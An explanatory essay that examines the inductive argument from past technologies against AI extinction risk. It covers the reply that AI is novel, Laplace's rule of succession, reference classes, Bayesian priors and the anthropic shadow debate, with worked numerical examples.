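# New properties of a technology and the inductive argument against catastrophe

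## The argument from past technologies and the reply that this one is different

The argument from the record is the inductive argument that a new technology will not cause catastrophe because earlier technologies did not. Catastrophe here means human extinction unless a lower threshold is given. The argument comes up whenever someone warns that an invention could end humanity, and at present it comes up mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). The usual reply is that the invention has a new property, a feature that earlier technologies lacked, so their history is a poor guide to it. People tend to give both the argument and the reply in a sentence or two, and they leave out the steps on which they disagree.

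### The argument, step by step

Written out, the argument from the record has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Since the invention of agriculture, people have introduced a large number of powerful technologies.
2. None of those technologies caused human extinction.
3. So the share of technologies that cause extinction is very low.
4. The new technology resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter for extinction.
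5. So the new technology will very probably not cause extinction.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, summarized this argument before attacking it: there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%. Laplace's rule of succession is one tool for calculating how low a rate that record supports.

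Hardly anyone disputes that humanity has survived its inventions so far. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 philosophy paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and worries that one of them is black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He accepts that nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but attributes this to luck. He also limits the claim of survival to humanity as a whole and to the inventors, because European ships and weapons destroyed indigenous populations in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

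The remaining premise is that the new technology resembles past ones. People who use the argument seldom state this premise, and it is the one critics dispute when they reply that the new technology is different.

### Harmless technologies and failed predictions

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron gives a current version of the argument. He lists warnings about AI, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within thirty years, and contrasts them with earlier forecasts that failed. On whether this time will be different, he writes, "That is possible, but we would bet against it."

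Two of Miron's six examples are fears of harm. In 1946 Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists wrote that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and in the 1960s people feared that automation would cause mass unemployment. In the other four, someone underrated a technology but did not predict harm. Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, Clifford Stoll thought online commerce would never work, Paul Krugman compared the internet's economic impact to the fax machine's, and Steve Ballmer gave the iPhone no chance of a significant market share. If these four mistakes bear on AI at all, they suggest that experts can underestimate what a new technology will do.

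Even without those four, the list supports an argument that differs from the one set out above. It runs:

1. People have often predicted that some technology was about to destroy civilisation.
2. Those predictions failed.
3. The present warning is a prediction of the same kind.
4. So the present warning is very probably wrong.

One argument is based on a count of technologies and the other on a count of warnings, and some cases belong in only one count. Tobacco and lead in petrol did great harm, and too few people worried about them, as another essay on Astral Codex Ten points out. If the threshold for catastrophe is set below extinction, both count as dangerous technologies, but neither was a false alarm. Overpopulation was a famous false alarm, but it is not a technology.

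In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor makes the argument from failed predictions by tracing popular fears of technological doom from the First World War to AI. The political scientist John Mueller makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). Landau-Taylor holds that each prediction has its own reasoning and that readers should judge it on its technical merits, so he does not treat the pattern as a refutation. He adds that the most careful forecasters speak only of possible scenarios, so events never publicly prove them wrong. A tally of failures therefore mostly counts the vivid predictions with specific dates that activists and journalists spread, and it is weaker evidence about the careful versions.

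### The reply from novelty

The reply also has more steps than people usually give it:

1. The new technology has a certain property.
2. No earlier technology in the record had that property.
3. The property affects whether a technology can cause extinction.
4. So the harmlessness of the earlier technologies is not a good reason to expect the new one to be harmless.

The new property can be a general one. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on answering sceptics of AI risk, credits Connor Leahy with the idea that technology's "blast radius", the most damage it can do, grows as it advances. The past record would then cover mostly technologies weaker than the next one. The property can also be specific to one invention. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the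 resulting models will make present estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant.

A third form of the reply is that "technology" is too broad a category to generalize from. *The Technology Bucket Error*, a July 2023 blog post, argues that it covers ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors, which have too little in common for the group's history to predict anything about one member.

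The first two premises are easy to satisfy because every invention is new in some respect, even a phone in a new colour. The reply therefore depends on the third premise, that the new property affects the risk of extinction, which writers who call a technology unprecedented often pass over. Some also infer "this will probably kill us" from "the record does not show that this is safe", which requires the further premise that the property makes extinction likely.

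### Base rates, odds and Bayes factors

Both sides make claims about probability, and the example of a late train can explain the terms. Suppose a commuter takes the 8:10 train every working day and records that it was late on 10 of 200 days. The *base rate* of an outcome is how often it has occurred among comparable past cases, so the base rate of lateness is 10 in 200, or 5%.

The 200 days are her *reference class*, the set of past cases that she counts as comparable. If it is snowing, she might instead count only snowy days, of which there may have been six. A narrower class gives her fewer cases, but they are more like today. Readers of *The Technology Bucket Error* disagree over the same trade-off. One commenter defends using the class of all technologies, arguing that nobody yet has an AI of the feared kind to test, so any narrower class relies on information that nobody has.

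The choice of reference class can determine the conclusion. Alexander contrasts the hundred harmless inventions with the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one in human evolution. He claims that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which would give a base rate near 100%. The biology is loose, and Bostrom says only that the technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* "probably" contributed to the end of the Neanderthals and Denisovans. But Alexander uses the figure to show how easily one can find a rival class, and he concludes that anyone who relies on a base rate must justify choosing that class over others.

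The commuter's *prior* is the probability she assigns before seeing the latest evidence. With no other information, she uses the base rate of 5%. *Odds* express the same probability as a ratio of cases for to cases against, which here is 10 late days to 190 punctual ones, or 1 to 19.

At eight o'clock she sees that the departure board lists no platform for her train. According to her notes, the board was blank at that hour on 5 of the 10 late days (50%) and on 19 of the 190 punctual days (10%). A blank board is thus five times as probable on a late day as on a punctual one. That number, 5, is the *Bayes factor* of the evidence, and it multiplies the odds:

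new odds = Bayes factor × prior odds = 5 × 1/19 = 5/19

Odds of 5 to 19 are a probability of 5 in 24, or about 21%. This matches her notes, in which the board was blank on 24 days and the train was late on 5 of them.

The Bayes factor for a technology is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the technology is dangerous than if it is harmless. A factor of 1 leaves the odds of danger unchanged, and a factor below 1 lowers them. The commuter could work out her factor from her notes, but nobody has notes on technologies that caused extinction. The factor for a technology therefore has to come from argument, and people can disagree about it in good faith.

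### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock worked out how new information can defeat an argument of this type. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he calls an inference defeasible if further information can force someone to give up the conclusion while keeping every premise. One of his examples is the statistical syllogism: this is an A, and an A is very probably a B, so this is a B. The argument from the record has this form, with "technology" for A and "harmless" for B.

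Pollock distinguishes two ways of defeating such an inference. Rebutting gives a reason to think the conclusion false. If an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, his report rebuts the generalisation that they are. Undercutting gives a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, but no reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose a reliable friend, Simon, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's report no longer counts as evidence, but Simon has given no reason to believe that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

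The commuter could encounter both kinds of evidence. An announcement that the 8:10's engine has failed rebuts her expectation of a punctual train. A notice that the 8:10 is taking a different route from this morning undercuts that expectation, because her 200 days of experience were on the old route and the new one may be slower or faster.

"This technology is new" is like the notice about the route. At most, it removes a reason for confidence without giving a reason to expect disaster. It doesn't always do even that, since a new coat of paint on a train is no reason to doubt that the train will run as it has before. The plainest way to undercut a statistical syllogism is to show that cases with some further property turn out differently. A commuter can do this with snow because she has a record of how the train ran on snowy days. Nobody can do it with a property that no earlier technology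 had, because there are no past cases to count. An argument that such a property matters has to rest on knowledge of how it works.

If a technology's new properties undercut the inductive argument, it is still unclear what probability of disaster to start from, because ignorance about the technology does not establish a high or a low one. Alexander proposes 50% for a statement about which one knows nothing, and demands a specific case for any other figure. He rejects the popular method of listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving extinction a 1% chance, because the outcomes need not be equally likely. His own 50% is open to a similar objection, since it depends on dividing the possibilities into exactly two.

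In Pollock's terms, failed predictions can undercut the step from "experts are alarmed" to "there is danger", as Simon's remark about Herbert does. If people would raise the alarm just as readily over a harmless technology as over a dangerous one, the alarm has a Bayes factor of 1, so it neither raises nor lowers the odds of danger. To justify his bet, Miron still needs the other argument, which counts technologies, or some separate reason to start from a low prior.

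### The charge that novelty claims cannot be refuted

Defenders of the argument from past technologies object that the reply "this one is different" can be made against any evidence. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection about AI. It criticizes a pattern of debate in which "any base rate or analogy is dissolved by positing a future system" powerful enough to break the comparison. For example, when someone notes that humans have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the answer is that those populations had human goals and limited power. When someone notes that the construction of computing hardware limits how fast AI can improve itself, the answer is that a sufficiently capable system would find a way around this limit.

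AgentMa sees three moves in the reply that this technology is different. The first is to call the technology superintelligence, which places it outside every sample. The second is to assume that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. The third is to describe the future system so loosely that it can differ from past cases in whatever way the argument requires. The claim then rests on the concept of intelligence, which no data can test, instead of on observation, where base rates count against it. In AgentMa's view, a prior that no observation can change explains why people with the same facts put the risk at 0.01 or at 0.5.

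The charge is strong when nobody has specified the property, but weaker when someone names it, explains how it would lead to extinction, and says in advance what observation would count against the claim. The post also offers little supporting evidence. It asserts that arguments of this form have produced poor forecasts, but gives no count of them.

Two comments on *But AI is Different* raise objections. One, whose author claims to be an autonomous AI agent, argues that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class is as poorly supported as taking it out of one. The other, by Vivek S, accepts past technologies as a guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but not to whether it can take over all intellectual work, since electricity and television had no comparable mechanism for doing so. Someone defending the argument from past technologies can also commit the fault that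 AgentMa describes, because a person who answers every proposed difference with "people always say that" has a prior that no observation can change.

### What a judge of the reply has to settle

Someone who has to decide whether a claimed new property defeats the argument from the record needs answers to these questions, in this order:

1. How many past technologies belong in the count, and how low a risk does a clean run of that length support?
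2. What dangers could a clean record fail to reveal, given that only survivors can look at it?
3. Does the new property bear on the ways in which a technology could cause extinction?
4. How do engineers and regulators decide whether an old safety record still covers a design with a new feature?
5. How often did people claim a dangerous new property for earlier technologies, and how did those claims turn out?
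6. If the property is relevant, how far should the probability move?
7. What evidence on the mechanism, meaning whether and how the property would produce the disaster, would move it further?
8. How accurate have forecasts from base rates been when the technology was new?
9. What do the answers imply for AI?

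## Counting the record and finding how low a risk it supports

The argument from the record starts from a count of zero extinctions. To get a probability, one also has to decide how many technologies the record covers. Alexander's hundred major inventions is a round number that suits a summary, but other ways of counting give anything from fewer than ten to several million.

### What goes into the count

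The steam engine, the locomotive and the steamship could count as three technologies or one. At the extreme, someone could treat each of the millions of patents granted as a trial that humanity survived. That count would be nearly worthless, because most patents cover things like hair clips, which nobody had reason to fear. Their harmlessness is evidence about similar inventions, and including them doesn't increase the small number of inventions that did look dangerous.

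A more useful count includes only technologies that a sensible person could have feared beforehand. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of base rates for judging the risk from AI, Freitas-Groff (2023) took a list of historic inventions and kept those for which he could construct a story of how they might bring about something like extinction. He admits that the selection is subjective, but it does at least make the past cases resemble the feared one. He also grouped the inventions into fairly distinct categories, which shortens the list a great deal. Grouping makes sense if the cases are not independent. For example, once humanity had survived muskets, its survival of rifles added little evidence.

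A technology also needs time to do its damage, so last year's inventions have barely been tested. Freitas-Groff gives separate estimates for extinction within ten years of an invention and within fifty. His figures imply about 92 inventions for the ten-year estimate and 81 for the fifty-year one, presumably because some inventions are more than ten years old but less than fifty. Even fifty years may be too short, since nuclear weapons passed that age in 1995 and could still cause a catastrophe.

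Whether the record contains any catastrophes depends on the threshold for catastrophe. Bostrom sets his at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, lists other thresholds in use, including the death of 10% of the population and, much lower, ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. No technology has caused human extinction, but tobacco has killed well over ten million people. A low enough threshold therefore adds disasters to the count. The count stays at zero if only extinction qualifies, but that is no evidence that lesser disasters are rare.

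Counting years instead of inventions suits a hazard that is always present, such as asteroids. The worked example below counts inventions because the question is whether the next one will be fatal.

### The rule of succession

Laplace's rule turns a count into a probability under two assumptions. The first is that every technology in the class has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The second is that, before anyone looks at the record, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The formula then follows from an argument about random points on a line.

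1. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and mark p at a random place on it.
2. For each technology, mark another random point on the line. The technology causes a catastrophe if its point falls to the left of p, which happens with probability p.
3. After n technologies the line carries n + 1 points, including p itself. They divide it into n + 2 gaps.
4. The next technology's point is equally likely to land in any of these gaps. The gaps differ in width, but nobody knows which are wide, and a new random point is as likely to come first in the order as last or anywhere between.
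5. If s of the n technologies caused a catastrophe, s points lie to the left of p, so s + 1 of the gaps do too. The chance that the next technology causes a catastrophe is therefore (s + 1)/(n + 2).

With a clean record, s is zero and only the leftmost gap means disaster, so the chance is 1/(n + 2). If two technologies out of a hundred had crossed some lower threshold, the chance that the next one would cross it would be 3/102, or 2.9%.

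### A hundred technologies and no catastrophe

Suppose that the class holds 100 comparable technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe. Laplace's rule gives 1/102, or 0.98%, for the next one.

That figure depends on the assumption about *p*. Statisticians often describe such assumptions with *beta distributions*. A prior of Beta(*a*, *b*) has the same effect as having already seen *a* catastrophes and *b* harmless technologies, so after *s* catastrophes in *n* technologies the estimate is (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). Laplace's assumption is Beta(1, 1), or one imaginary case of each kind. Another common choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on values of *p* close to 0 or 1 and gives an estimate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

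Both priors are supposed to represent knowing nothing about p, yet one estimate is twice the other. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice between "noninformative" priors makes no material difference in many applications but does when the record contains no events. Someone can then push the estimate as close to zero as they like by letting a and b shrink together towards zero. They conclude that such priors are not really noninformative here.

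A third figure is how high p could be before the clean record became surprising. If every technology carries a risk p, the chance that 100 in a row are harmless is (1 − p) to the power of 100. That chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so statisticians call about 3% the *95% upper bound*. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, but only for series of more than 30.

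A risk below the bound may still be large. If each of 100 technologies had a 1% chance of ending humanity, there would be a 37% chance that humanity survived them all. That record would be unsurprising, so it can't rule out a 1% risk.

The upper bound is also the wrong number to use in further calculations, even for someone who wants to be cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, Casey, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% when they used the upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used their average estimate, which also drew on what experts knew about the test. The seemingly cautious choice made the danger to her look smaller. Someone who plans to multiply the odds of catastrophe by a Bayes factor should likewise start from the average, 0.98% or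 0.5%, rather than the 3% bound.

### The next hundred

The same record gives much less comfort about a long run of inventions than about the next one. After 100 harmless technologies, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next is harmless at 101/102. If it is, the chance for the one after rises to 102/103, and so on. The chance that all of the next 100 are harmless is the product:

101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201 = 101/201

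Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves 50.2%. So a person who accepts the rule and takes comfort from the 0.98% must also accept roughly even odds of a catastrophe somewhere in the next hundred inventions. (Someone who kept the risk fixed at 1/102 would get only a 37% chance of a clean run. The rule is more hopeful because each further harmless technology lowers the estimate for the rest.)

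A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior instead gives a 71% chance that the next hundred technologies cause no catastrophe. That is better, but still far less reassuring than people want the argument to be. Both figures assume that the next hundred technologies are like the last hundred.

### What a real count gives

Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives a risk estimate of 1/(2 + 2n) after n inventions and no extinctions. He made three counts of inventions, and the number in each can be calculated from his published estimates for the fifty-year period. The 99% bound is the risk at which a record with no extinctions would have only a 1% chance of occurring.

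| Count | Implied number | Laplace's rule | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 4.5% |
| Single threatening inventions | about 81 | 1.2% | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Categories of threatening invention | about 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Threatening inventions, second estimate | about 7 | 11% | 6.33% | 48.7% |

For the second estimate of single inventions, he worked out what share of emerging technologies people plausibly claim could cause extinction. He then used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found equally alarming. This gave about 7, compared with about 81 from his direct search.

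Freitas-Groff's estimates of the risk range from 0.61% to 6.33%, a factor of ten, even though he used the same history and the same formula for each. They differ only because his lists count different numbers of past inventions as belonging to the class, and a longer list gives a lower risk. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as what history shows is therefore accepting the list behind it. Freitas-Groff thinks all of the estimates are probably too high, because the calculation starts from even odds and leaves out everything else people know, including humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

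### Counting years

When the record is counted in years rather than inventions, the estimate depends on how long a trial is, even though years look like the more objective unit. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Sevilla and Erdil of the research institute Epoch illustrate this with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada counts the decade as one trial, and Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet. Byron counts ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%, from the same record. Using days or seconds as trials would bring the answer even closer to 50%.

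The cause is the starting assumption. Laplace's rule assigns an even chance to the event in the first trial, whatever a trial is. For Ada, a quiet decade had a prior probability of 1/2. For Byron it had one of 1/11, since he needed ten quiet years in a row. Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence by taking the limit as the trials become infinitely short. After T years without the event, the chance that the next t years also pass without it is then

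T/(T + t)

A period without a catastrophe therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again, which is almost the same as the chance the rule gave that the next hundred technologies would cause no catastrophe.

The new formula no longer depends on the choice of time unit, but it still depends on the starting date. Civilisation is roughly 10,000 years old, and a record of that length without extinction gives a chance of 100/10,100, or about 1%, that extinction will come in the next century. If we count only from the first nuclear weapon in 1945 to 2022, the record is 77 years long and the chance is 100/177, or 56%. Hardly anyone should believe the second figure. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance in cases like this, where the observation period is short and people have other reasons to expect that the event is a long way off.

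Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, makes a similar contrast with a different formula, 1 divided by three times the number of years. Humanity's 200,000 years give an annual extinction risk from natural hazards of about 2 in a million, and the 77 years of nuclear weapons give about 4 in 1,000. Several studies have used this reasoning to conclude that man-made risks are far larger than natural ones. They may well be, but the calculation doesn't show it, because the result depends only on the length of each record and would be the same if nuclear weapons were exactly as safe as natural hazards.

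Baum's formula also requires the risk to stay constant, and he doubts that it does even for asteroids and volcanoes, since the society they would hit has changed so much. The assumption is worse for technology, because counting years treats a century with ten dangerous inventions the same as a century with none. Counting inventions is a better way to judge whether a particular invention will be the first fatal one, even though people will disagree about which inventions to include.

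### The urn

Bostrom's urn illustrates the same calculation. Each ball is an invention, and a black ball is one that by default destroys its inventors. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed blessings). Laplace's rule estimates the share of black balls after 100 draws without one, provided that every share was equally probable at the start and that each draw is random.

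Bostrom does not calculate such a share. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. He calls it an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. The record of past draws is much weaker evidence about the whole urn than about the next draw. Suppose that one ball in a thousand is black. A hundred draws would then produce no black ball 90% of the time, and the next draw would be fairly safe. But after about 700 draws, the chance of having drawn a black ball would be 50%. A person can therefore think the next invention is harmless and still expect continued invention to end in catastrophe.

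The calculation counts only outcomes, so it leaves out how close a draw came to being black. One of Bostrom's examples starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, but nobody knew in 1933 that it would be hard. Bostrom asks what would have followed if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, so that any science student could destroy a city. The calculation counts nuclear weapons as one harmless draw, with the same weight as the bicycle.

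The draws are also not random. Inventors reach the easy ideas first, and each invention makes others possible, so the hundred-and-first ball may come from a part of the urn that no earlier draw could reach. This is the reply from novelty, restated in terms of the urn. Bostrom's definition also depends on what happens "by default", which varies with how well states can police their citizens and cooperate with each other, so the same invention could be black in one century and grey in another.

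### What people knew at the start

The most common objection to Laplace's rule is that it overstates the risk of things that have never happened. Before any trials, n is zero, and both the rule and a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior give a probability of 1/2. On that estimate, the first plough had an even chance of exterminating humanity. People had good reasons to think the risk was lower, but the rule does not take them into account. Later harmless trials shrink the error, but even a hundred of them do not remove it.

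A medical example shows how large the error can be. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The 3/n shortcut gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But the shortcut ignores what radiologists already know about contrast agents. Suppose that, before the trial, they expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and were 95% sure that it was no more than five times as risky. The upper bound is then 0.11% and the average estimate 0.022%. Drug regulators require the shortcut for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look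 more frequent than it is.

The same correction works for technology. Suppose someone would have put the risk from a typical powerful invention at 1 in 1,000 before seeing how any of them turned out. One prior with that mean is Beta(1, 999). After 100 harmless technologies, it gives a risk of 1/1,100, or 0.09%, which is less than a tenth of Laplace's figure. But the estimate is low mainly because of the person's initial opinion, since the record only lowered it from 0.10% to 0.09%.

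So the objection is sound, but people who use it to defend the argument from the record have to allow background knowledge as evidence, and that knowledge can raise the estimated risk as well as lower it. What people knew about ploughs was reassuring, but they usually disagree about whether what they know about a new technology is equally reassuring, and counting the record cannot settle that disagreement.

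### From one in a hundred to one in a million

A record of 100 comparable technologies without a catastrophe, taken alone, supports an estimate of between 0.5% and 1% for the next one, and makes a risk much above 3% hard to believe. If the list of truly comparable cases is shorter, the estimate rises to several per cent. Survivorship may weaken even this evidence, because nobody would be alive to record a failure.

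People who dismiss a warning often have a far smaller risk in mind, such as one in a million. To reach that figure with Laplace's rule, someone would need 999,998 comparable technologies without a catastrophe. Lowering the 95% upper bound to one in a million would take three million. Humanity has not invented that many potentially dangerous technologies. The estimate for natural hazards in Baum's example comes close to one in a million a year only because the record covers 200,000 years, and no modern technology has a record nearly that long.

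The missing factor of ten thousand has to come from the prior. One could assume that the risk was about one in a million to begin with, in which case the hundred harmless technologies add practically nothing. A subtler assumption is that technologies are all alike, so that either practically none of them could cause extinction or a good share of them could. A hundred harmless technologies are then strong evidence against the second possibility. With a prior of Beta(0.0001, 0.9999), for example, they bring the estimate down from 1 in 10,000 to about one in a million. But this works only if ploughs, reactors and whatever comes next share one level of risk, which a person who points to a new property denies.

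Estimates of a one-in-a-million risk are still often reasonable. Nobody needs a track record to be that confident about a new hair clip, because anyone can see what hair clips do and that they could not lead to everyone's death. An estimate that low for a technology people do fear needs the same kind of support, which means an account of the ways it could kill everyone and evidence that none of them would happen.

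## Checking what a clean record cannot show

Taken at face value, a record of a hundred harmless technologies gives an estimate of about 1% for the chance that the next one will cause a catastrophe. That estimate could be too low because only survivors can consult the record, because the danger may not have existed long enough to cause a catastrophe, or because people may have prevented catastrophes by methods that would fail with the next technology.

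### The anthropic shadow

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone who counts such catastrophes will find none. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this effect leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that could destroy all observers. The "shadow" refers to past disasters that nobody could discover because they would have prevented the discoverers from existing.

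Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. (Scientists once thought that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, but *Extinction of the human species* cites newer evidence against this.) Suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a million years is 50%, and that humanity's chance of surviving one is 10%. Now imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

- On 500 planets there is no eruption, and people survive on all of them.
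- On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on 50.

People survive on 550 planets, 50 of which have had an eruption. Survivors who used that share to estimate the risk would get about 9%, but the true risk is 5.5 times as high.

If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly cause extinction. They apply this to an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived 4.5 billion years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues reject the Earth's survival as evidence because nobody would be here to notice if one of those collisions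 had destroyed it.

Technologies that cause extinction have a Q of zero by definition. If this reasoning is right, no evidence supports the argument from the record.

### Why survival is still evidence

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the factor of 5.5 compares a true risk of 50% with what survivors would see, whereas people looking at a record don't know the true risk. They have to infer it from what they see, including the fact that they are still alive, which would be improbable if the risk were high.

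Suppose, for example, that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50% or 1 in 11, and that both are equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%. People have lived through eleven periods and found traces of one eruption.

1. The chance of surviving eleven periods is 0.14% if the risk is 50%, and 39% if it is 1 in 11. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by 281 to 1.
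2. Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 39% if the risk is 50%, and 9.9% if it is 1 in 11. This favours the higher risk by 3.9 to 1.
3. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower risk by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

Someone who ignored survival and treated the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses would also get 72 to 1. The evidence from survival in step 1 cancels the selection effect in step 2. Survivors with a long record can therefore treat the frequency they observe as a fair estimate of the risk. This holds even if every eruption would be fatal. Survivors could not then find an eruption in their past, but a long past is still evidence that eruptions are rare, just as 1,000 tails in a row are evidence that a coin seldom lands heads.

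The anthropic shadow is persuasive partly because it resembles familiar cases of survivorship bias. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he chose people who were still alive. He would have learned a lot if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100. The dispute over the anthropic shadow is about whether humanity is more like the centenarians or the young people.

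To settle it, he adds a Martian called Jill, who is safe on her own planet and would have recorded the end of life on Earth if it had happened. She sees a long history without a fatal eruption and concludes that the risk is low. An Earthling with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows. He also knows that he is the Earthling, but that has no bearing on volcanoes. Her case also suggests a test for selection bias, which is whether the same history would reassure an outsider who would have survived the catastrophe.

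Thomas concedes that one of his assumptions is open to dispute, namely that people should apply ordinary chances even when an outcome changes how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence deny this. Denying it has a serious drawback, because the right odds for an ordinary coin toss could then depend on how the toss affects future population. Thomas's reply seems stronger, and if it is correct, Laplace's rule needs no correction for survivorship.

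Two limits remain on what survival can show, one of which concerns how deadly a disaster would be. When Ćirković and colleagues treat the lethality of disasters as unknown, a past without disasters does not change the probability of any level of lethality. Each disaster that people survive makes a high lethality less probable. Nobody has fought a war with thousands of nuclear warheads, so history contains no direct evidence on whether humanity would survive one.

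The other is that survivors may have taken damage. A contributor to the discussion of *A Pin and a Balloon*, an essay on this problem, points out that a tank that enemy fire happened to miss in a dozen battles is as sound as any other tank, while a plane full of holes may still be flying but be unable to land. A run of survival is evidence about the risk during the run, and it is evidence about later risk only if the survivors are still in the condition they started in.

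### Smaller disasters

Even someone who rejects Thomas's reply can avoid most of the bias by counting disasters that people would probably survive. The table uses the formula from *Anthropic Shadow* and assumes a true risk of 50%.

| Chance that humanity survives the disaster | Share of survivors with one in their past | Factor by which they underestimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
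| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 99% | 49.7% | 1.005 |

An accident that killed a million people, or even 10% of humanity, would leave billions to record it. The history of such disasters is therefore almost free of selection bias and can serve as indirect evidence about larger ones. Ćirković and colleagues suggest extrapolating from small asteroid impacts to large ones, though they admit that it is unclear where the extrapolation should start. Extrapolation has a further problem for technology, because it assumes that a disaster that killed everyone would come about in the same way as one that killed thousands.

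Astronomers can also estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed the people counting. We can't check technologies this way, because nobody can observe what other civilisations' inventions did to them.

### How long the danger has existed

A record can be too short even if it is free of selection bias. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of *Homo sapiens*, at least 200,000 years, to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including ones nobody has thought of. If the risk is μ per year and stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They asked how large μ could be before survival to the present became too improbable to believe.

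μ can be at most 2.3/t if "too improbable" means less than 10%, and at most 13.8/t if it means less than one in a million. The first two rows below give their results, and the third gives the result of applying the same formula to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapon.

| Record | Length | Highest yearly risk, 10% threshold | Highest yearly risk, one-in-a-million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
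| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 years | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 amounts to about 0.1% per century, and a yearly risk of 1 in 36 amounts to 94%. As with Baum's figures, the estimates differ only because the records differ in length.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether selection could have distorted the natural bound. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species able to study its past will find that it is long. They tried four models of how species develop science. In the simplest, where the ability arises by a single chance step, the bound changed by at most a factor of about two. This is because, if extinction were frequent, most species that survived to develop science would have done so early and would find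 only a short past. The distortion was severe only in models where early science was practically impossible, which the researchers consider implausible. On Thomas's view, no correction is needed.

Researchers could also check the bound for *Homo sapiens* against similar species, including extinct ones. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for technology that includes failures. The highest of the fossil estimates they collected for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. The median species in the human lineage lasted about 620,000 years. Both figures are consistent with the bound.

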